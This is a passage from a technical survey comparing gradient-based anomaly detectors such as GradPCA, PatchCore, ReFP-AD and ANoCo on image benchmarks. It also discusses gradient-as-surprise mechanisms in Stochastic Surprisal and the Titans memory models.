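They take the low scores in the first row as evidence that the gradient is necessary. But distance to the anomaly prototype doesn't depend on the class prototypes, while $\pi(h)$ depends on both and requires no derivative. The second row comes close to testing $\pi(h)$ alone, although the L1 norm also depends somewhat on direction. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from comparing the distances to the two kinds of prototype. The nearest-neighbour search adds another 0.018 on near anomalies and 0.014 on far ones.

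The location of the anomaly prototype can matter more than either. For near anomalies on ImageNet, placing it at the average of the class prototypes gave an AUROC of 0.713, while building it from corrupted images gave 0.835. ElAraby and colleagues also built a separate prototype for each foreign collection from 100 of its own images and tested on the rest. This raised the score from 0.789 with the standard prototype to 0.910. A user wouldn't normally have those images, so the result mainly shows how much knowing about the anomalies helps.

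GROOD processed all the CIFAR-10 test sets in 130 seconds, whereas the feature-based nearest-neighbour method took 434. GROOD was faster largely because it uses an approximate search that examines only part of the stored data. The same search method would also speed up a comparison of features.

### GradPCA and the neural tangent kernel

GROOD can store a reference for every training image because its gradients have no more entries than feature vectors. Full parameter gradients are much larger, and storing them for 50,000 images would take about 5 terabytes for a network with 25 million weights. GradPCA, the method of Seleznova and colleagues, needs only one average gradient per class.

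Its justification comes from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how learning from one input affects the network's output for another. For a network with a single output $f$, the kernel is the inner product of two parameter gradients:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(x') .$$

If a small step of size $\eta$ moves the weights along the gradient for $x'$, the output for $x$ changes by about $\eta K(x,x')$. When $K(x,x')$ is near zero, the step has almost no effect on the output for $x$.

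In well-trained classifiers, the kernel tends to be large for two images of the same class and small for images of different classes. Researchers call this neural tangent kernel alignment. In the ideal case, all images in a class have the same gradient, so the gradients of all normal images lie in a space with at most as many dimensions as there are classes. GradPCA finds this space with principal component analysis (PCA), which identifies the directions in which a set of vectors varies most:

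1. Average the gradients of the training images in each class, and subtract the overall average gradient $\bar g$ from each result. The $C$ differences form the columns of a matrix $G$.
2. Find the eigenvectors $V$ and eigenvalues $\Sigma$ of $G^{T}G$. This matrix has only $C$ rows and columns, however many weights the network has.
3. Convert the eigenvectors into directions in the space of weights, $U = GV\Sigma^{-1/2}$, and keep the leading ones that account for 99% of the variation.
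4. For a new image, compute

$$s(x) = \frac{\|U^{T}(\nabla_w f(x)-\bar g)\|}{\|\nabla_w f(x)-\bar g\|} .$$

The score is the cosine of the angle between the centred gradient and the normal space, so a low value marks an anomaly. For example, suppose the normal space consists of the first two of three dimensions. A centred gradient of $(3,4,1)$ makes an angle of about 11 degrees with this space and scores 0.98, while $(3,4,12)$ makes an angle of about 67 degrees and scores 0.38. GradCon instead uses the cosine of the angle between the gradient and a single average direction.

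A classifier has one output per class, so GradPCA has to combine them into one score before differentiating. Seleznova and colleagues describe the default as the highest class score in one place and the average class score in another. The gradient of the highest score depends on which class the network predicts. But if a linear layer follows the features, the derivative of the average score with respect to the features is the same for every image, so only the activations can distinguish one image from another.

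By default, GradPCA differentiates with respect to the weights of the last hidden layer. This gradient depends on both the backpropagated error and the layer's input, by the error-times-input rule, so GradPCA can use information that the final features may have lost. A method without a backward pass could also use that input directly.

### What the GradPCA guarantee covers

Seleznova and colleagues prove that some inputs must be anomalous if normal gradients occupy a restricted space. Their theorem applies to any representation $\phi(x)$, such as features or gradients. Let $S$ be the average of $\phi(x)\phi(x)^{T}$ over the distribution of normal inputs. If $\phi$ is continuous at $x$ and $\phi(x)$ has a component outside the column space of $S$, then $x$ lies outside the region where normal inputs can occur.

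To see why, suppose normal inputs could occur at such an $x$. By continuity, nearby inputs would also have a component in the extra direction. These inputs have positive probability, so the average $S$ would include variation in that direction, which contradicts the assumption that it has none.

A second theorem allows for error in estimating $S$. If $S$ has rank $C$, its smallest non-zero eigenvalue is $\lambda$, and the estimate is wrong by at most $\epsilon$, an input is certainly anomalous when the squared score satisfies

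$$s(x)^2 < 1-\frac{2\epsilon}{\lambda-\epsilon} .$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, any squared score below 0.78 proves that the input is anomalous. Once $\epsilon$ reaches a third of $\lambda$, the right-hand side is zero or less, so the theorem can't be used to identify any anomalies.

The guarantee works in only one direction, because an anomaly whose gradient lies inside the normal space can still pass. If normal gradients fill the whole available space, the method detects nothing. A user also can't verify from a finite sample that the true matrix has exactly rank $C$, or know $\epsilon$, so in practice they have to set the threshold from data, as with other detectors. The theorems hold for any representation, so by themselves they give no reason to prefer gradients to features.

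### GradPCA against the same idea applied to features

Seleznova and colleagues tested GradPCA on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each dataset, they used two classifiers of similar accuracy, one pretrained on a larger collection and one trained only on that dataset. GradPCA had the highest average AUROC across the six classifiers and almost always ranked among the top three methods.

The table gives averages over six foreign collections for the pretrained CIFAR-100 classifier, a ResNetV2-50. GradOrth is another method based on gradients.

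| Method | Based on | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Output | 58.4% | 0.855 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features | 42.7% | 0.907 |
| Nearest neighbours | Features | 32.8% | 0.922 |
| GradOrth | Gradients | 31.8% | 0.929 |
| GradPCA | Gradients | 27.9% | 0.940 |
| Kernel PCA | Features | 23.1% | 0.954 |

Kernel PCA is the most informative comparison because, like GradPCA, it fits a low-dimensional space to normal examples. It applies a fixed non-linear function to the features before PCA, and needs neither a backward pass nor class labels. Its AUROC was higher than GradPCA's on five of the six foreign collections and almost the same on the sixth. On this classifier, features therefore worked at least as well as gradients for describing normal data in a low-dimensional space. GradPCA's higher average over all six classifiers suggests that gradients may make the approach more consistent.

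GradPCA needs one pass over the training data to compute the class averages, then one gradient per test image. On CIFAR, it ran about as fast as detectors that use only the network's output, and on ImageNet it processed more than 100 images per second. The best layers to take gradients from varied between models, so restricting the gradient to one layer saves time but may reduce accuracy. Combining GradPCA with DICE, a method that discards less important weights, lowered its AUROC on the pretrained CIFAR-100 classifier from 0.940 to 0.935.

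The classifier's training had a larger effect than many of the differences between detectors. The nearest-neighbour method's AUROC was 0.839 on a ResNet-34 trained only on CIFAR-100 and 0.922 on the pretrained network. The energy score's AUROC barely changed, at 0.843 and 0.855. Seleznova and colleagues conclude that methods that compare an input with normal examples, including GradPCA, benefit most from general-purpose features. Detectors that rely on signs of abnormal behaviour, such as low confidence, are more competitive on networks trained from scratch.

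## Defects on manufactured goods: gradients against feature distances and reconstruction

The defect-detection collections MVTec AD and VisA pose a different problem from foreign datasets, because only a small part of each anomalous image is unusual. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (Zhai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes both collections. MVTec AD has 5,354 photographs, 3,629 for training and 1,725 for testing. They fall into 15 categories, ten of objects such as bottles and screws and five of surfaces such as leather and wood. VisA has 10,821 photographs in 12 categories, and 1,200 of them show defects.

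Zhai and colleagues also pasted artificial defects of increasing size onto a photograph and measured how far each one moved the features computed by two large pretrained networks. The distance grew with the defective area, so a small scratch moves the features of the whole image only a little.

Scoring patches separately avoids this dilution. Suppose a detector divides an image into 784 patches, normal patches score about 1, and a scratch raises the scores of eight patches to 3. The highest patch score rises to 3, but the average over the image rises to only 1.02, which a change in lighting could also cause.

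### How PatchCore works

Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, introduced PatchCore, which needs no training beyond that of an existing image classifier:

1. A classifier pretrained on ImageNet, with its weights fixed, processes every flawless training image. PatchCore takes features from two middle stages of the network, because the last stage loses fine detail and mainly describes ImageNet's categories.
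2. At each position, PatchCore averages the features over a neighbourhood of three by three positions. Each resulting vector describes a patch and a little of its surroundings.
3. The vectors from all the training images form a memory of normal patches.
4. PatchCore shrinks the memory. It repeatedly selects the patch farthest from those already selected, until it has, for example, 1% of the original number.
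5. For a test image, it measures the distance from each patch to the nearest one in memory. The largest distance gives the image's anomaly score, with an adjustment that raises the score if the nearest stored patch is itself unusual. The separate distances, arranged by position, show where the defect is.

*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) puts the memory's initial size at about 200,000 vectors for a category with 200 to 300 images. Selecting the farthest patches helps keep rare but normal details in the memory. If 990 of 1,000 patches show plain metal and ten show a printed logo, a random 1% sample misses the logo about 90% of the time, and the detector would then flag the logo on every item. PatchCore's rule selects a logo patch almost immediately, because it is far from all the plain-metal patches.

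On MVTec AD, PatchCore reached an average AUROC of 0.991 with a quarter of its memory and 0.990 with 1%. Using 1% also cut the time per image from 0.6 seconds with the full memory to 0.17 seconds. PaDiM, which needs well-aligned items because it treats each position separately, reached 0.979 at best. PatchCore misclassified only 42 of the 1,725 test images, but Roth and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on those same images, which a factory could not do.

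Euclidean distance treats all feature directions alike. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma, 2026) rescales the features by their covariance, so the nearest-neighbour distance becomes a Mahalanobis distance. Together with a more efficient way of building the memory bank, this raised the average AUROC from 0.981 to 0.986 on three private datasets of vials and ampoules. On MVTec AD, the modified method was slightly less accurate than the original PatchCore but reduced peak memory use from 5.41 to 2.78 gigabytes.

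### Autoencoders that repair images

*Noise & Pattern* (Bauer and Müller, 2025) compares early and recent reconstruction methods with PatchCore on MVTec AD. The other methods' scores come from their original publications, so image sizes and training procedures may differ. The table gives AUROCs for ranking whole images and individual pixels.

| Method | How it detects defects | Images | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
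| AnoGAN | Reconstruction by an adversarially trained generator | 0.554 | 0.748 |
| VAE | Reconstruction | 0.861 | 0.859 |
| RIAD | Filling in removed patches | 0.913 | 0.948 |
| DRAEM | Repairing artificial defects | 0.980 | 0.973 |
| PatchCore | Feature distance | 0.992 | 0.984 |
| FAE | Repairing artificial defects | 0.999 | 0.994 |

FAE, Bauer and Müller's own method, is an autoencoder that scores an image by the difference between input and output, much as the plain VAE does. They argue that ordinary autoencoders fail because their training rewards accurate copying whether or not the image has a defect. FAE is instead trained to repair images. Each training input $\hat x$ is a flawless image $x$ with patches of foreign texture pasted in, and the target output is $x$.

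FAE also adds the same random noise $\epsilon$ to the input and to the target:

$$L = \|f(\hat x+\epsilon)-(x+\epsilon)\|^2 .$$

For small noise, $f(\hat x+\epsilon)\approx f(\hat x)+J\epsilon$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the input. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in each pixel and we ignore the curvature of $f$, the average loss is therefore approximately

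$$\|f(\hat x)-x\|^2+\sigma^2\|J-I\|^2 .$$

The first term rewards repairing the defect. The second pushes $J$ towards the identity matrix $I$, so small variations in the input pass through unchanged. This helps the network reproduce the fine grain of normal material, which would otherwise add to the reconstruction error. Adding noise only to the input would push $J$ towards zero and blur that grain.

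The improvement from 0.861 to 0.999 required no gradients at test time. GradCon's advantage over a plain autoencoder is therefore weak evidence of how gradients would compare with reconstruction by a network trained to repair defects. But Bauer and Müller may also have fitted their method to the benchmark. They report that adding thin, curved artificial defects helped in several MVTec AD categories, and that the transistors needed extra rotations in training. They limit their claims to damage such as scratches and dents, and exclude errors such as the wrong number of parts.

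### Harder tests than MVTec AD

A detector with an AUROC of 0.999 ranks only one in 1,000 pairs of a defective and a flawless image in the wrong order, compared with eight in 1,000 for PatchCore. MVTec AD can therefore barely distinguish the best detectors.

Lendering, Akdag and colleagues (2026), in *ReFP-AD*, tested five detectors on two newer collections: Real-IAD, which has more varied products and defects, and MVTec AD 2, which has higher-resolution images and more precise annotations. HGAD, which uses a normalising flow, had scored 0.984 on MVTec AD but scored 0.824 on Real-IAD and 0.620 on MVTec AD 2. The best of the five, ReFP-AD, scored 0.825 on Real-IAD and 0.724 on MVTec AD 2. Lendering and colleagues didn't test PatchCore or the leading reconstruction methods on these collections, so the results don't show how much those methods' scores would fall.

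Pixel scores can make a detector look too good, because most pixels are ordinary background that is easy to rank below a defect, and these pixels dominate the score. On Real-IAD, ReFP-AD's AUROC was 0.988 for pixels but only 0.825 for images. On MVTec AD 2, Lendering and colleagues used a stricter measure, based on how much of each defective region the detector covers while flagging at most 5% of normal pixels. ReFP-AD scored 38.6%, and the next best detector scored 23.8%.

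A detector can also fail on MVTec AD itself when some of its training images contain defects. *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (Das and Bhuyan, 2026) added noisy copies of defective test images to the normal training data. PatchCore's AUROC was 0.805 when 10% of the training images were defective and 0.688 when 20% were. PatchCore's rule for choosing which patches to keep in memory probably makes this worse, because defective patches tend to lie far from the others and are therefore likely to be kept. Similar defects will then be close to a stored patch.

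### ReFP-AD and the pull towards normal features

A search found no parameter-gradient score with results on MVTec AD. ReFP-AD, published in August 2026, uses an input gradient. This suits small defects because each patch has its own features, so one backward pass gives a separate gradient for every patch. A parameter gradient instead adds up the contributions of all patches, because they share the network's weights.

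ReFP-AD starts with patch features from a fixed DINOv2 network, each a vector of 1,536 numbers. After standardising them for each product category, it applies a learned transformation. This moves the normal features into new coordinates $u$, where they roughly follow a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. Another small network then assigns each transformed feature an energy $E(u)$, which defines a probability density:

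$$p(u) = \frac{e^{-E(u)}}{Z} .$$

The constant $Z$ makes the total probability equal to 1. Training lowers the energy of normal features and raises the energy of features that the model generates itself by taking noisy steps downhill. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $u$, the energy is the surprisal minus a constant, and the two have the same gradient. The anomaly score of a patch is the gradient's length:

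$$S(u) = \|\nabla_u E(u)\| = \|\nabla_u(-\log p(u))\| .$$

Moving the features a small distance against this gradient makes them more probable, so the negative gradient acts like a force pulling them towards normal data. For a Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation $\tau$ in every direction, the energy is $\|u\|^2/(2\tau^2)$ and its gradient is $u/\tau^2$. The force points at the centre, and a patch twice as far away gets twice the score.

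An input gradient describes how to change the patch to reduce its surprisal under the model, whereas a parameter gradient describes how to change the model's parameters to do the same. The two are equivalent for a Gaussian whose only adjustable parameter is its mean, because moving an observation towards the mean reduces the surprisal exactly as much as moving the mean the same distance towards the observation. A network with many layers has no such simple correspondence.

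The input gradient also depends on the scale of the features, so directions with little variation can dominate the score unless the detector puts all directions on a common scale. Without the learned transformation, ReFP-AD's AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.911 on MVTec AD and from 0.973 to 0.870 on VisA. Lendering and colleagues attribute the drop to unstable training of the energy network, so it doesn't isolate the effect of scale on the score.

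The gradient can be zero at an improbable point. In the earlier example with normal clusters at −5 and +5, the surprisal at 0 is high, but the gradient is zero because the two clusters pull equally in opposite directions. This blind spot is narrow, since the gradient is already 2.2 at 0.1, compared with about 1 for a normal observation one standard deviation from the centre of its cluster. The energy itself would not have this blind spot.

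### ReFP-AD's results

The table gives image AUROCs for detectors that use one model for all the product categories. The results come from Lendering and colleagues' comparisons.

| Method | Basis of the score | MVTec AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaDiM | Feature distance | 0.842 | 0.868 |
| MPDR | Energy model | 0.960 | 0.865 |
| HGAD | Density from a normalising flow | 0.984 | 0.971 |
| ReFP-AD, without the energy | Length of the transformed feature | 0.975 | 0.962 |
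| ReFP-AD | Length of the energy gradient | 0.986 | 0.973 |
| Dinomaly | Reconstruction of features | 0.997 | 0.989 |
| INP-Former++ | Reconstruction of features | 0.998 | 0.989 |

ReFP-AD did better than the other density and energy models but worse than the best reconstruction methods. PaDiM is older than DINOv2 and relied on weaker features, so ReFP-AD's lead over it isn't evidence that gradients work better. When Lendering and colleagues trained a separate ReFP-AD model for each category, its scores rose to 0.992 and 0.977.

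The length of the transformed feature, $\|u\|$, is a strong score and needs no energy network or backward pass. If the transformation worked perfectly, normal features would be exactly Gaussian and the energy gradient would be $u/\tau^2$. Both scores would then rank patches identically, so learning an energy can only help where the transformation is imperfect.

The gradient improved detection most in the hardest categories. It raised the AUROC from 0.828 to 0.899 on MVTec AD's screws and from 0.857 to 0.931 on one of VisA's two macaroni categories. This comparison leaves out the energy itself, which is available before the backward pass, so the improvement may come from the learned energy and not from its gradient.

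The results depended on how long the transformation was trained. After 250 epochs, the AUROC on VisA was only 0.731. Lendering and colleagues stop training earlier, based on measures of the transformed features' shape. These measures require no defective images, so a user could use them too.

ReFP-AD takes about 300 milliseconds per image on an H100, a powerful Nvidia processor, even when the DINOv2 features are already available. The transformation probably takes most of this time, because it evaluates its network 40 times for each patch. Computing the energy takes one forward and one backward pass through a smaller network.

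### ANoCo and the distance to conformity

A patch's pull towards normal data measures how steeply the energy would fall, not how far the patch would have to move. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly as Non-Conformity via Training-Free Graph Laplacian Energy Minimization*, score a change in the features instead. Their detector, ANoCo, published in May 2026, compares the features $f$ of each patch with those of several similar normal patches, $r_1, r_2, \dots$, and gives greater weight $w_j$ to closer matches. It then finds the adjusted features $\tilde f$ that minimise

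$$\sum_j w_j\|\tilde f-r_j\|^2+\lambda\|\tilde f-f\|^2 .$$

The first term draws the patch towards its normal matches, and the second holds it near its original features. Seo and colleagues describe this as an energy on a graph that links test patches to normal ones. With no links between test patches, each patch has its own exact solution. If $W$ is the sum of the weights and $\bar r$ the weighted average of the normal matches, the required change is

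$$\tilde f-f = \frac{W}{\lambda+W}\,(\bar r-f) .$$

With $W=3$ and $\lambda=1$, a patch at a distance of 4 from the average of its matches moves by 3. The anomaly score is the squared length of the change, multiplied by a factor that grows with the change in direction.

This calculation links the energy gradient to feature distance. At the patch's original position, the energy's gradient is $2W(f-\bar r)$ and its curvature is $2(\lambda+W)$. Dividing the gradient's length by the curvature gives the length of the required change. ANoCo therefore corrects the gradient for curvature, which ReFP-AD does not do. But the result is still the distance to an average of normal patches, scaled down by a factor that depends on the weights. ANoCo differs from other feature distances mainly in how it chooses and weights the normal patches, although Seo and colleagues present it as an alternative to scoring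 by similarity.

The experiments support this reading. Changing $\lambda$ from $10^{-24}$ to 100 made little difference, and at the lowest value the patch moves almost all the way to the average. The choice of normal patches mattered more. ANoCo first finds the normal patch most similar to the test patch, then adds other normal patches only if they are more similar to that match than the test patch is. With one flawless image per category, this rule raised the AUROC from 0.958 to 0.979 on MVTec AD and from 0.905 to 0.927 on VisA.

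With one flawless image, more than half of ANoCo's lead over PatchCore on MVTec AD comes from using a newer pretrained network. PatchCore scored 0.834, while ANoCo scored 0.897 with the same network and 0.979 with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2.

With all the training images, ANoCo reached 0.994 on MVTec AD and 0.987 on VisA. Seo and colleagues compare this with a nearest-neighbour detector that also used all the images, with DINOv3 features, but scored only 0.837 on MVTec AD. That score is suspiciously low, because a nearest-neighbour detector with a single normal image reached 0.877 in another of their tests, and PatchCore had reached 0.991 with much older features.

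### Gradients that locate a defect

Some detectors compute the anomaly score without gradients and use backpropagation only to find the pixels that influenced it. Das and Bhuyan's detector, for example, combines three outputs of the forward pass into its score: a deviation from normal scores, a classifier's uncertainty and the highest values in a predicted map of defects. It then differentiates each output with respect to the image and an inner layer's features, and averages and smooths the sizes of these derivatives to make a heat map.

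A gradient of this kind measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, not how abnormal the pixel is. If the score were a fixed weighted sum of the pixels, its gradient would be the weights, so every image would get the same heat map wherever its defect was. If the score were instead the squared distance between the inspected image and a normal reference image, the gradient would be twice the difference between them, so it would mark the defect correctly.

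When 10% of the training images were defective, Das and Bhuyan's heat maps had a pixel AUROC of 0.929 on MVTec AD, slightly above PaDiM's 0.924, and 0.858 on VisA, well below PaDiM's 0.960. Their detector also trained on ten labelled defective images per category, which PaDiM does not use, so these results aren't comparable with those in the earlier tables.

### Pretrained features on one-class CIFAR-10

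Pretrained features also made a large difference on the one-against-the-rest CIFAR-10 test. In *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020) passed each image through a classifier pretrained on ImageNet and measured its average squared distance to the nearest normal images in feature space. The average AUROC was 0.925, even though they didn't train the network on CIFAR-10. Kwon and colleagues reported 0.664 for GradCon the same year. For cars, the distance between pretrained features scored 0.977, compared with 0.353 for the plain autoencoder's reconstruction error.

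Judging by two other results, pretraining could account for nearly all of the 0.261 gap between GradCon and the nearest-neighbour method. Bergman and colleagues still scored 0.919 when they replaced all the stored images with a single average. Deep SVDD also measures the distance to one centre, but it learns its features from the normal images alone, and it scored 0.648. The networks differ in other ways too, but because the two methods score images so similarly, most of the 0.271 difference probably comes from the features.

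The second result shows that a network can learn better features from the normal images alone. MHRot does this by predicting how far each image has been rotated or shifted, and it scored 0.901. A better training task can therefore close about nine-tenths of the gap without ImageNet. Neither result shows that gradients are a poor way to score an image. Testing that would require comparing a gradient score with a feature distance, both computed from the same pretrained network.

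Networks pretrained on ImageNet also have an unusual advantage on CIFAR-10, because ImageNet's labelled categories include many of the same animals and vehicles. Pretrained features still helped on images less like ImageNet's, but the scores were lower. On microscope images of white blood cells, the nearest-neighbour method scored 0.829 and MHRot 0.605. The nearest-neighbour method also did worse when the normal images were more varied. With nine CIFAR-10 classes as normal and the tenth as the anomaly, its average AUROC was 0.717.

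Later detectors adapt the pretrained network to the normal class instead of leaving it fixed. Ferrari and colleagues note that the work on PANDA, one such detector, drew attention to the risk of feature collapse, in which the network learns to give every image nearly the same features. An anomaly would then be as close to the normal examples as any other image.

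## Models that use the gradient as an explicit surprise signal

The methods described so far compute gradients to detect anomalies. Two other lines of work explicitly treat the gradient as a measure of surprise. One passes it to a second network as a description of an image, and the other uses it to decide what a memory should store.

### Stochastic Surprisal and free energy

Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2023), in *Stochastic Surprisal*, start from the free-energy principle, a theory of the brain developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. On this theory, the brain has an internal model that predicts what the senses will report. When a prediction fails, the brain can revise the model, which is perception, or act on the world to bring the two closer together. Both reduce a quantity called free energy. If $q(z)$ is the current belief about the hidden causes $z$ of an observation $x$, the free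 energy is

$$F = \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z)\,\|\,p(z|x)\right) - \log p(x) ,$$

a divergence plus the surprisal. The divergence is never negative, so lowering free energy lowers a ceiling on surprisal.

Prabhushankar and AlRegib look for the same two parts in the losses of neural networks, but these correspond only loosely. For an autoencoder, they treat the reconstruction error as the divergence and the penalties on the code as the surprisal. A variational autoencoder does minimise free energy, but its loss splits into a reconstruction term and the distance of the code from its prior, neither of which is the surprisal. For a classifier, they write the cross-entropy loss as a divergence plus the entropy of the output. With one correct label, however, the cross-entropy equals the divergence alone. For example, if a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.105,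 which does not include the output's entropy of 0.325.

Their measure doesn't depend on these identifications. They define stochastic surprisal as the gradient of a loss with respect to the weights, computed for every answer the network could give. They call each answer an "action", although neither the image nor the network changes. "Stochastic" refers to treating all answers as equally likely.

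For a classifier with $N$ classes, let $\tilde y$ be the output and $a_i$ a target with a 1 for class $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The loss for that class and its gradient at the last layer are

$$A_i = \|a_i - \tilde y\|^2 , \qquad \nabla_W A_i = 2(\tilde y - a_i)\,h^{T} ,$$

where $h$ is the feature vector. The method repeats this for all $N$ classes and joins the results into one long vector. A second network with three layers then uses the vector to classify the image again. For a ResNet-18 and ten classes, it receives 640 numbers, 64 for each class. Computation grows in proportion to the number of classes, which Prabhushankar and AlRegib acknowledge would be prohibitive when there are many.

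### Tests on distorted images and image quality

Both networks were trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested on the distorted images of CIFAR-10-C. The second network raised the average accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 from 67.9% to 71.4%. The gain was largest for glass blur, at 8.2 percentage points, and less than 0.4 points for changes in brightness or saturation. Gains were larger when the distortion was more severe, and smaller when the original classifier was already robust. A classifier trained with noisy images improved from 76.9% to 78.0%, and one trained with AugMix, which combines chains of image alterations, improved only from 89.85% to 89.89%.

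These gains may not come from the gradients. As with GradNorm, the gradients contain only information that the forward pass already provides, in this case $h$ and $\tilde y$. The second network also replaces a single layer with three. A fair control would train the same three layers directly on the features, but Prabhushankar and AlRegib compare the second network only with the original classifier.

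Prabhushankar and AlRegib also use gradients to estimate how good a damaged image looks to people. The existing method UNIQUE encodes the damaged image and an undamaged copy with an autoencoder and measures how well the two codes match. Prabhushankar and AlRegib first project both images onto the decoder's gradients. This raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.872 to 0.908 on the MULTI-LIVE collection and from 0.869 to 0.877 on TID2013. On a third collection, the correlation fell from 0.820 to 0.800 in one half and from 0.825 to 0.815 in the other. That collection's reference images are themselves damaged, and its ratings come from other algorithms.

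Neither application measures surprise. Stochastic surprisal is a long vector, and the method neither reduces it to a degree of surprise nor ranks images by how unfamiliar they are. Because the classifier must be insensitive to distortion while the quality measure must be sensitive to it, the two tasks show only that the gradients contain usable information about an image. Lee and colleagues came closer to testing surprise when they used gradient sizes to separate clean images from distorted ones, though they trained their detector on labelled examples of both.

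### Titans and its memory

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a family of models from Google Research that use the gradient to update a memory rather than to detect anomalies. Most language models rely on attention, which compares each token (a word or part of a word) with the tokens before it, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Titans models limit attention to a short stretch of text and use the memory for the rest. The memory is a small neural network $M$ whose weights change as the model reads.

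Two learned projections turn each token $x_t$ into a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The memory should return the value when given the key, so its loss is

$$\ell(M_{t-1};x_t) = \|M_{t-1}(k_t)-v_t\|^2 .$$

Let $g_t$ be the gradient of this loss. The simplest version takes one step of gradient descent for each token:

$$M_t = M_{t-1}-\theta_t\,g_t .$$

Behrouz and colleagues call this gradient the surprise. They describe it as a gradient with respect to the input, but the equation subtracts it from the memory's weights, so it must be a parameter gradient.

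If the memory is a single matrix and the key has length one, the gradient is twice as long as the error. An error of length 10 gives a gradient of length 20, and a step with $\theta = 0.1$ reduces the error to 8. The gradient has length 16 when the same key and value appear again, and 12.8 the time after that, so the pair becomes less surprising as the memory stores it.

The loss in Titans measures how well the memory can map a key to a value, both of which come from the current token. It reflects what the model expected only to the extent that the token's representation already includes its context. Google Research's plain-language account, *Titans + MIRAS*, makes the signal sound more like the surprisal of the next word. In its example, a memory that already expects an animal word has a small gradient when the input is "cat".

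### Past surprise and forgetting

Behrouz and colleagues add past surprise because a single gradient can miss what follows a surprising event. After several large steps, the memory may reach a flat region of its loss, where gradients are tiny, and so store little of the text that comes next. They compare this with human memory, in which a surprising moment can hold our attention long enough for us to remember the whole episode. The full update is

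$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1}-\theta_t\,g_t, \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1}+S_t .$$

The new gradient is the momentary surprise, and $\eta_t S_{t-1}$ is the past surprise, a decaying sum of earlier gradients. This update is gradient descent with momentum. The factor $1-\alpha_t$ shrinks the memory's old weights at each token, so with $\alpha_t = 0.01$, about 37% of their value remains after 100 tokens. The model learns to set $\eta_t$, $\theta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ for each token, so it can drop the past surprise when the subject changes.

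Suppose one token has a gradient of length 10, the next few have gradients of length 0.1, and $\eta$ is always 0.9. Five tokens later, the old gradient still contributes 5.9 to the sum and the current one only 0.1. The memory therefore keeps changing after the surprising token, but the gradient carried forward helps store that token, not the ones after it. If the rates are constant and we ignore forgetting, every gradient eventually counts $1/(1-\eta)$ times, here ten times, whether or not it follows a surprise, so momentum alone gives the later tokens no extra weight.

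Soon afterwards, some of the same researchers noted in *ATLAS* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2025) that Titans can still memorise individual tokens and miss their context. ATLAS instead computes the loss over a window of recent tokens, so each update has to fit several of them together.

Removing either momentum or forgetting made Titans worse. Without momentum, the memory module's perplexity (a measure of how badly a language model predicts text) rose from 27.01 to 28.98, and its accuracy on a long-context test fell from 92.7% to 87.1%. Without forgetting, the figures were 29.04 and 85.6%. These results support the update rule but not its interpretation as surprise. Removing a convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens raised perplexity almost as much, to 28.73.

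An independent reimplementation gives less support to the idea that the memory learns much on its own during use. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) found that including the memory raised a film recommender's average ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44. But when they froze the rest of a language model and updated only the memory on new text, accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place over 50 passes. Their models were small, and they suspect the frozen projections no longer suited the changing memory.

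### Storing and flagging

Titans updates its memory on every token, and a larger gradient produces a larger change. Unlike an anomaly detector, it has no threshold and does not flag inputs. Because its weights change, the signal is closer to Bayesian surprise than a fixed network's gradient is.

The difference matters when an anomaly recurs. If a machine starts scratching every item on a production line, a fixed detector gives the hundredth scratched item the same score as the first, if the two are identical. A memory like the one in Titans would gradually learn the scratch, and its surprise signal would fade. That saves storage but would be a serious fault in an inspection system.

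### Whether the gradient follows the error

The gradient can measure surprise only if it grows as the memory's output gets further from the target, and that depends on the loss. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *It's All Connected*, propose alternatives to squared error that are less sensitive to extreme inputs. The absolute error has a derivative of constant size. The Huber loss behaves like squared error up to a limit $\delta$ and like absolute error beyond it. Other models use a dot-product loss, $-\langle M(k),v\rangle$, whose derivative with respect to the memory's output is $-v$, which doesn't depend on that output.

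The table gives the size of the backpropagated error at the memory's output when that output is a single number and the correct value is 2.

| Loss | Output 2.1 | Output 3 | Output 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| Huber, $\delta = 1$ | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dot product | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With the dot product, the signal doesn't depend on what the memory already contains, so a familiar pair and a new one with the same value are equally "surprising".

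In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) tested whether models of this kind work by memorising. They reversed the sign of the memory's gradient, so that each update made the memory's answers worse, and retrained the whole model. A language model's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19, and an image classifier's accuracy rose from 79.3% to 79.6%. In a simplified version of the language model, removing momentum also improved perplexity, from 16.12 to 15.97. They conclude that the updates mix information from different tokens and don't store surprising ones for later retrieval.

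Both models use the dot-product loss. Reversing its gradient only changes the sign of the values, and the rest of the model can learn to compensate. Liu and colleagues expect their theory to cover Titans but didn't test it. With squared error, the signal depends on what the memory has already learned, so the same reversal could do more harm.

*Nested Learning* (2025) uses the word "surprise" more narrowly, for only one factor in the parameter gradient, the backpropagated error at a layer. It describes this error as a measure of how surprising the layer's output is, given its input. The other factor in the gradient is the layer's input itself.

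### Position bias in surprise-gated memory

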